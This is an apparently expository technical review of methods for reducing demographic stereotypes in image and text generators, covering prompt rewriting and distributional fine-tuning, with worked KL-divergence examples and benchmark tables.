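Many recent image generators contain a language model that interprets the request, guided by a built-in system prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) replace that prompt using a method called FairPro. It has the language model identify the stereotypes it might bring to a request, then write a new system prompt for that request alone. The new prompt should keep whatever the user specified and vary the rest, so "a female data engineer" stays female while her age and ethnicity can change.

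They compared it with other approaches on prompts that named only an occupation. The bias score runs from 0, when every group appears equally often, to 1.

| Approach | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| Same fairness instruction for every prompt | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed fairness instruction made both models slightly worse, even though all the prompts were open, where an instruction to diversify should help most. FairPro helped, but both models remained far from an even split. Across the whole benchmark, it lowered Qwen-Image's gender score from 0.925 to 0.816, and its age score only from 0.978 to 0.958.

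These results don't show whether FairPro would have prevented the Gemini errors. The target is an even split for every attribute the user doesn't state, so a model could score worse for drawing only men as popes. The bias score also leaves out any attribute the user does state, so it can't detect when a model draws a man for "female data engineer". Park and colleagues give example pictures that keep the stated attribute, along with general scores for how well pictures match their prompts. On SANA, the match score fell slightly in the occupation test, from 0.275 to 0.262.

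### What newer models do

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, tested more recent models on 1,831 open prompts, such as "a mover helping with relocation". They chose prompts that Qwen-Image tended to answer with a stereotype, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary requests. Another model rated each picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype.

OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, the highest of four models, although 99.6% of its pictures matched the prompt. Following prompts well evidently doesn't stop a model from using stereotypes to fill in details the prompt leaves out. Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16, but its average excludes the 21.2% of requests for which it returned no picture, mostly ones about race, religion or profession. All the prompts were open, so the test doesn't show whether either model would now draw the Founding Fathers correctly.

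Dai and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the prompts for Qwen-Image to make the pictures less stereotypical. They scored the results from 0 to 100, giving credit only to pictures that still matched the original prompt, and more credit to less stereotypical ones.

| What the rewriter knew | Score |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 27.4 |
| Nothing about the stereotype | 26.6 |
| The closest match from a list of stereotypes | 30.3 |
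| The closest match, with the right one removed from the list | 26.2 |
| The exact stereotype | 36.0 |

When the rewriter wasn't given the stereotype, it changed the mover to "a professional mover" in work clothes, which doesn't address gender. When it was given the stereotype, it added "regardless of gender". A gate therefore has to identify the right attribute as well as decide whether to diversify. The evidence for the improvement is fairly weak, because the same model wrote the prompts and scored the pictures. When a different model scored a sample, none of the methods improved the combined score significantly.

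This may explain why rewriting worked so well in *Beyond Overcorrection* and so badly for Park and colleagues. *Beyond Overcorrection* wrote a specific gender and race into the prompt. Park and colleagues' rewriter could turn "a doctor" into "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which lets the image model draw the same doctor as before.

Even a specific instruction doesn't always work. For the prompts where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotypical attribute but only 54% of requests for the opposite one. It drew the stereotype anyway for 31% of those opposite requests. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every sampled picture. Stable Diffusion 3 had an even larger gap.

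At Qwen-Image's rates, a system that specified each attribute half the time would get the stereotypical one in about 64% of pictures and the opposite one in about 27%, with most of the rest unclear. To get equal numbers, it would have to specify the opposite attribute about 81% of the time. The right percentage would differ from prompt to prompt, so the developer would have to measure it for each one.

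## Correcting the system by training

Training changes the model instead of the prompt, so a trained model could show women in half its pictures for "a doctor" without any hidden instruction. But the effect on individual prompts depends on which outputs the developer averages over. A target of 50% women across all outputs can produce a very different model from a target of 50% for each prompt.

### One factor for every output with the attribute

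Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, showed how to train a language model to meet a distributional constraint, such as that half of all its texts mention a female character. Many models would satisfy this constraint, including one that only produces the same two sentences. They therefore look for the model closest to the original in KL divergence that satisfies the constraint, to preserve the original's fluency.

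Write a(x) for the original probability of an output x and p(x) for its new probability. Suppose a share s of the original outputs have the attribute, and the target is m. The chain rule splits the divergence of the new model from the original into three parts:

D(p‖a) = divergence of a share of m from a share of s
+ m × divergence among outputs with the attribute
+ (1 − m) × divergence among the other outputs

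The first part depends only on s and m, so training can't reduce it. The other two are zero if outputs within each group keep their original proportions to one another. The closest model therefore multiplies the probability of every output with the attribute by m/s, and that of every other output by (1 − m)/(1 − s). Another way to write this is

p(x) = a(x) exp(λφ(x))/Z

where φ(x) is 1 for outputs with the attribute and 0 for the rest. The formula multiplies every output with the attribute by one factor, exp(λ), and then divides everything by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. The factor equals m(1 − s)/(s(1 − m)).

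Nobody can list every possible text, so Khalifa and colleagues draw a large sample from the original model and find the λ that gives the reweighted sample the right average. They then train the model to approximate the reweighted distribution.

The same factor applies to a text about a nurse and a text about an engineer, which causes problems when those contexts have different baselines.

### What a pooled target does to three occupations

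Suppose women make up 90% of the nurses a model generates, 10% of the engineers and 10% of the CEOs. With equal numbers of each occupation, the pooled share of women is 36.7%, and the developer trains the model towards 50%.

If the developer supplies the prompts, the mix stays fixed and only the shares within each context can change. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the number of women per man. Raising a context's share of women adds to the divergence, and each further increase adds more when the odds have already risen by a larger factor. If the odds had risen by a larger factor for engineers than for nurses, the model could reach the same average with less divergence by producing slightly fewer women engineers and slightly more women nurses. The total divergence is therefore lowest when the odds rise by the same factor in all three contexts.

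Here it is about 3.27. The odds for nurses rise from 9 to 29.4, a share of 97%. The odds for engineers and CEOs rise from 1/9 to about 0.36, a share of 27%.

Khalifa and colleagues didn't use prompts, so their models also determined what each text was about. The factor is then about 1.73 and applies to all texts about women. Since most texts about nurses are about women, texts about nurses also become more common.

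| | Original | Pooled target, fixed prompt mix | Pooled target, subjects free to change | Target for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women among nurses | 90% | 97% | 94% | 50% |
| Women among engineers | 10% | 27% | 16% | 50% |
| Women among CEOs | 10% | 27% | 16% | 50% |
| Nurses as a share of outputs | 33% | 33% | 44% | 33% |
| Pooled share of women | 37% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Divergence from the original (bits) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

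Both pooled versions hit the target exactly while moving nurses away from an even split. This happens because, as the last row shows, fixing the pool with the same prompts takes only about a sixth of the change needed to fix each prompt, and letting the subjects change reduces this further.

If the pooled share is already 50%, training does nothing. In the earlier example, the factor would be 1 even though all four occupations were skewed.

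Fixed prompts get the same factor. If 1% of the original model's Founding Fathers are women, a factor of 3.27 raises that to about 3%. Fixed prompts can also distort the open ones when their outputs are correct. If a fifth of the prompts rightly produce only men, the others have to average 62.5% women to bring the pool to 50%.

The problem comes from the constraint, so reaching the same distribution another way doesn't avoid it. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) generate candidates from another model and randomly discard some of them. One of their tests, based on Khalifa's work, requires every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women. If the original model writes about more women in biology than in physics, the closest distribution that meets both requirements will include more biologists.

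Khalifa's framework also lets a developer avoid pooling by setting a separate constraint for each occupation. For nurses, the developer could count each woman nurse as +1, each man nurse as −1 and everything else as 0, and require an average of zero.

### A separate target for each prompt

*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to models that respond to prompts. Each prompt has its own target distribution. The training loss measures the model's distance from each prompt's target before averaging over prompts, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

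The constant Z now differs between prompts and is estimated from several outputs for each one. For the yes-or-no constraints tested, Z is the share of the original model's outputs that are already correct. If Z is 50% for one prompt and 1% for another, leaving it out would initially give the first prompt 50 times as much influence on training. A version that used the same constant for every prompt did much worse.

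In one experiment, a small translation model was trained to write number words as digits, so that "two" became "2". On 5,000 sentences that weren't in the training data, the success rate rose from 0.6% to about 70%. A standard reinforcement-learning method also raised the success rate, but did so by adding all the digits to the end of each translation.

These constraints don't set proportions. To get 50% women for every occupation in the example above, the developer would need different factors for different prompts: 1/9 for nurses and 9 for engineers and CEOs. But a fixed prompt does need a yes-or-no constraint. The people who belong in the picture depend on the group named in the prompt, just as the correct digits depend on the sentence.

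The direction of the KL divergence also helps, because Korbak and colleagues use the divergence of the target from the outputs, which stays finite for fixed prompts. If the target is 0% women and 2% of the outputs show women, this divergence is only 0.03 bits.

The experiments covered translation, summaries and computer code, so they don't show how well the method works for pictures of people. The 70% is also an average over sentences, so it could hide sentences that the model always gets wrong.

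*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) brings per-prompt targets to image generators. Its loss uses optimal transport, which assigns pictures to the target classes with the least total change. The loss does not require an exact split within each batch, which the paper describes as too strict. A generator that is equally likely to draw a man or a woman will produce exactly eight of each in only 20% of batches of 16. Two more losses limit side effects, one by comparing each picture with the original model's output and the other by comparing generated faces with real ones.

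### Sixteen pictures for each caption

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 to vary skin tone. They generated captions for 240 million Pinterest pictures of people and removed those that mentioned race or ethnicity. Each training step used 128 captions, with 16 pictures per caption. A classifier sorted the pictures into four skin tones, and the reward was highest when every caption produced four pictures of each tone.

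They tested the result on 100 occupations and on 200 descriptions of people with random objects. The score is the distance from a uniform spread and ranges from 0 to about 0.87.

| Distance from a uniform spread | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.556 | 0.453 |
| People with objects | 0.576 | 0.498 |

For occupations, the change is like going from 73% of pictures in one skin tone to 64%, with the rest spread evenly over the other three. This is an improvement, but the skin tones are still far from evenly distributed. Chance accounts for part of the remaining gap, since a model equally likely to produce each skin tone would still score about 0.2 on sets of 16 pictures. The main text doesn't specify how many pictures the test used, or whether the researchers scored each prompt before averaging.

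Diversity training also lowered the model's preference score, a program's prediction of how much people will like its pictures, from 0.273 to 0.093. Training only for human preference made skin tones less varied, raising the distance from 0.567 to 0.659. Training for both, and for correct combinations of objects, gave a preference score of 0.701 and a distance of 0.499. Skin tones were then nearly as varied as with training for skin tone alone, which gave a distance of 0.479.

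Scoring each caption separately stops prompts from cancelling each other out, but every caption has the same target. Removing captions with words such as "African" or "Asian" keeps the training from overriding a stated ethnicity. This filter wouldn't remove "a portrait of George Washington", and the reward for that caption would be highest if three-quarters of the pictures had the wrong skin tone. Zhang and colleagues didn't test fixed prompts, so nobody knows how much the training damaged the results for those prompts.

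### Children's stories about eight professions

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, also look for the closest model that meets a set of averages. They offer two training losses:

- The reward loss first estimates the factors in Khalifa's formula, then rewards outputs accordingly.
- The relax loss adds a penalty for missing the targets to a penalty for moving away from the original model.

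The relax loss subtracts the error expected from sampling, much as Lum and colleagues do for audits. Without this correction, training on small batches can move the model away from the target. With 16 outputs per prompt and a target of 90% men, the expected squared error is lowest when the model produces about 93% men, because the share of men varies less from batch to batch when the model is more one-sided.

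The paper reports success with hundreds of simultaneous constraints only in simulations. There, the relax loss removed most of the error even with 1,000 constraints. The reward loss usually failed with more than 30, because no set of factors could fit the sample. The real applications had 99 constraints for proteins, five for pictures of animals and eight for stories.

For the stories, Smith and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 9B. The prompt asked for a children's story beginning "Once upon a time there was a lawyer named", or the same with another profession. The main character was a woman in only 18% of the lawyer stories. Adding a request for male and female characters with roughly equal probability reduced the imbalance across professions but left much of it, so the researchers kept the request and added training.

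The constraint set a target of an even split between men and women for each of the eight professions. Each training step used 64 stories per profession, and the final test used 2,048. The score was the absolute gap between the shares of men and women in each profession, averaged across professions. A surplus of men in one profession therefore couldn't offset a surplus of women in another, in either the constraint or the score.

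The relax loss left less than a third as much imbalance as Khalifa's method, but it moved the model further from the original. The reward loss did slightly better than Khalifa's method and moved the model about the same distance. Khalifa's method was applied to each profession separately for this comparison, which confirms that it doesn't have to use a pooled target.

A story counts as +1 for a woman, −1 for a man and 0 if the program can't tell. The target is an average of zero, so a model could meet it by using ambiguous names rather than by balancing women and men. In the paper's sample stories, the doctor and the lawyer were both called Ben before training and Sam afterwards, but a few samples aren't enough to tell whether this was common.

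The animal experiment has a different weakness. An image model that could produce a category called "wildlife" drew too many lions and very few foxes or wolves. After training with the relax loss, one summary of the distance from an even split fell from 0.306 to 0.101, but the individual shares were less encouraging:

| Animal | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 16.7% | 35.9% | 22.5% |
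| Leopard | 16.7% | 27.0% | 16.7% |
| Cheetah | 16.7% | 17.5% | 10.9% |
| Tiger | 16.7% | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| Wolf | 16.7% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Fox | 16.7% | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| None of these | 0% | 0.3% | 8.3% |

The shares of tigers and cheetahs ended up further from the target than they started. About one picture in 12 showed none of the six animals, often because it showed a cat or a dog instead, and some others blended several animals. Training a model towards the right proportions can therefore produce pictures that are individually wrong.

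### A different target for each occupation

*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the per-context targets that an audit needs. It covers 25 British and 14 American occupations, each with its own target. In one version, the target is the occupation's recorded share of men and women, and in the other it is an even split.

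Their method trains the model to draw a hidden marker that stands for an attribute, such as "woman", and then write a response to match. One part of the training uses KL divergence to give the markers the right probabilities for each occupation, and the other rewards responses that match their marker. This resembles a gate that picks a gender at random and writes it into the prompt, except that the trained model supplies the probabilities.

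The main test asked for the gender directly, with questions such as "What is the gender of the nurse?" in 100 different wordings per occupation. Jiang and colleagues calculated the error for each occupation and then averaged. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were:

| Average error (points) | UK, recorded shares | UK, even split | US, recorded shares | US, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.2 | 30.8 | 13.0 | 30.6 |
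| Target stated in the prompt | 20.9 | 33.1 | 23.1 | 40.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on examples | 14.4 | 8.0 | 24.7 | 5.1 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 19.3 | 50.0 | 17.7 | 50.0 |
| New method | 9.3 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

The new method's error of 4.6 points is almost as low as this test can measure, since even a perfect model would average about 4 points of error with 100 answers per occupation. Stating the percentages in the prompt made the results worse, probably because the model handles each request separately.

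When the target was an even gender split, the model trained with direct preference optimisation always gave the same gender for a given occupation. A share pooled across occupations could have hidden this failure.

The averages still hide variation across occupations. For the recorded British shares, the new method's error averaged 9.3 points with a standard deviation of 9.2, so at least one occupation must be off by about 18 points or more. The smaller Qwen model's error on the recorded American shares fell only from 15.9 points to 15.8.

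The method also did little for gender in stories. When the prompt asked for a day in the life of a worker, the error was 34 points for the even British target and 38 points for the American one, both before and after training. The method did reduce the error for the mood of the stories, from 42 points to 32.

Smith's stories had a name right after the profession, so training had to change only the next word or two. A story about a day at work may not reveal anyone's gender until much later. A developer who tests only direct questions could conclude that the model is fixed when its ordinary writing hasn't changed.

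### Constraints, scores and fixed prompts

| Method | Where the constraint applies | How the researchers scored it | Fixed prompts about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | All outputs together | Pooled share | Not tested, no prompts |
| Korbak and colleagues | Each prompt, with its own correct answers | Share correct over all test prompts | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each caption, with the same uniform target | Distance from uniform, order of averaging not specified | Not tested |
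| Smith and colleagues, stories | Each profession, with the same even target | Each profession, then averaged | Not tested |
| Jiang and colleagues | Each occupation, with its own or an even target | Each occupation, then averaged | Not tested |

Some of the recorded shares in the last row are very uneven, such as about 96% men in American construction and extraction jobs. But a woman in one of those jobs isn't an error, so a model that does well on these shares could still get the Founding Fathers wrong.

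### Samples and rare outputs

Per-prompt training needs several outputs for the same prompt at each step. With 16 outputs and a true share of 50%, the measured share has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. With 64 outputs, the error is about six points. Training can tolerate more noise than an audit because random errors tend to average out over many steps. But the story experiment still used 512 stories per step for 200 steps, or about 100,000 stories for eight professions. At the same number per profession, 1,000 professions would need 12.8 million stories.

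A developer can select different prompts at each step, as Zhang and Korbak did, but rare contexts then get little training. With 128 prompts per step, a context that makes up one in 10,000 prompts would appear about 13 times in 1,000 steps. The training loss therefore dilutes rare contexts too, and oversampling rare fixed prompts helps here as it does in an audit.

Some attributes are also rare within a context. Training can only reward pictures that the model produces, and Imagen 3 drew the two darkest skin tones at a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, fewer than one in 20 batches of 16 pictures would contain one with either tone.

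Smith and colleagues simulated this problem by trying to halve the probability of a rare outcome, using batches of 100. Training removed 80% to 90% of the error when the outcome started at 1%, but only about half when it started at 0.1%. Below that, the results got worse. Larger batches would probably help, but they would require more compute.

### Prompts outside the training set

No developer can train on every prompt, so the training has to carry over to new ones. When Smith and colleagues tested six professions that weren't in the training set, four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced.

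Jiang and colleagues trained on the British occupations and tested on the American ones. Both Qwen models did well, but with an even target the two Llama models had errors of 13.4 and 12.0 points, compared with 10.1 and 8.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. The paper describes the two lists of occupations as significantly different, so some occupations may appear in both, and the table's caption calls the test data British. Both problems weaken the result as evidence about new occupations.

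Training that carries over to new prompts may be harmful for fixed prompts. If training on "a lawyer" and "a judge" also affects "a US senator from the 1800s", the model could start making the kind of mistake Gemini made, but with no instruction in the prompt to remove. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original offers limited protection. In the story experiment, the penalty applied only to stories about the eight professions, so it didn't directly restrict changes on other prompts. Zhang and colleagues also kept training on ordinary captioned pictures, which might help preserve what the model has learned about named people and groups, but they didn't test this.

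A safer design would include fixed prompts in the training, each with its own target, and hold others back for testing. The developer could then check whether the open prompts had improved without new errors on the held-back fixed prompts. Jiang's method could accept such targets, since a target of 100% men is also a pair of probabilities. But to handle a new prompt, the model would also have to learn which prompts leave gender or race open, and none of these experiments tested that.
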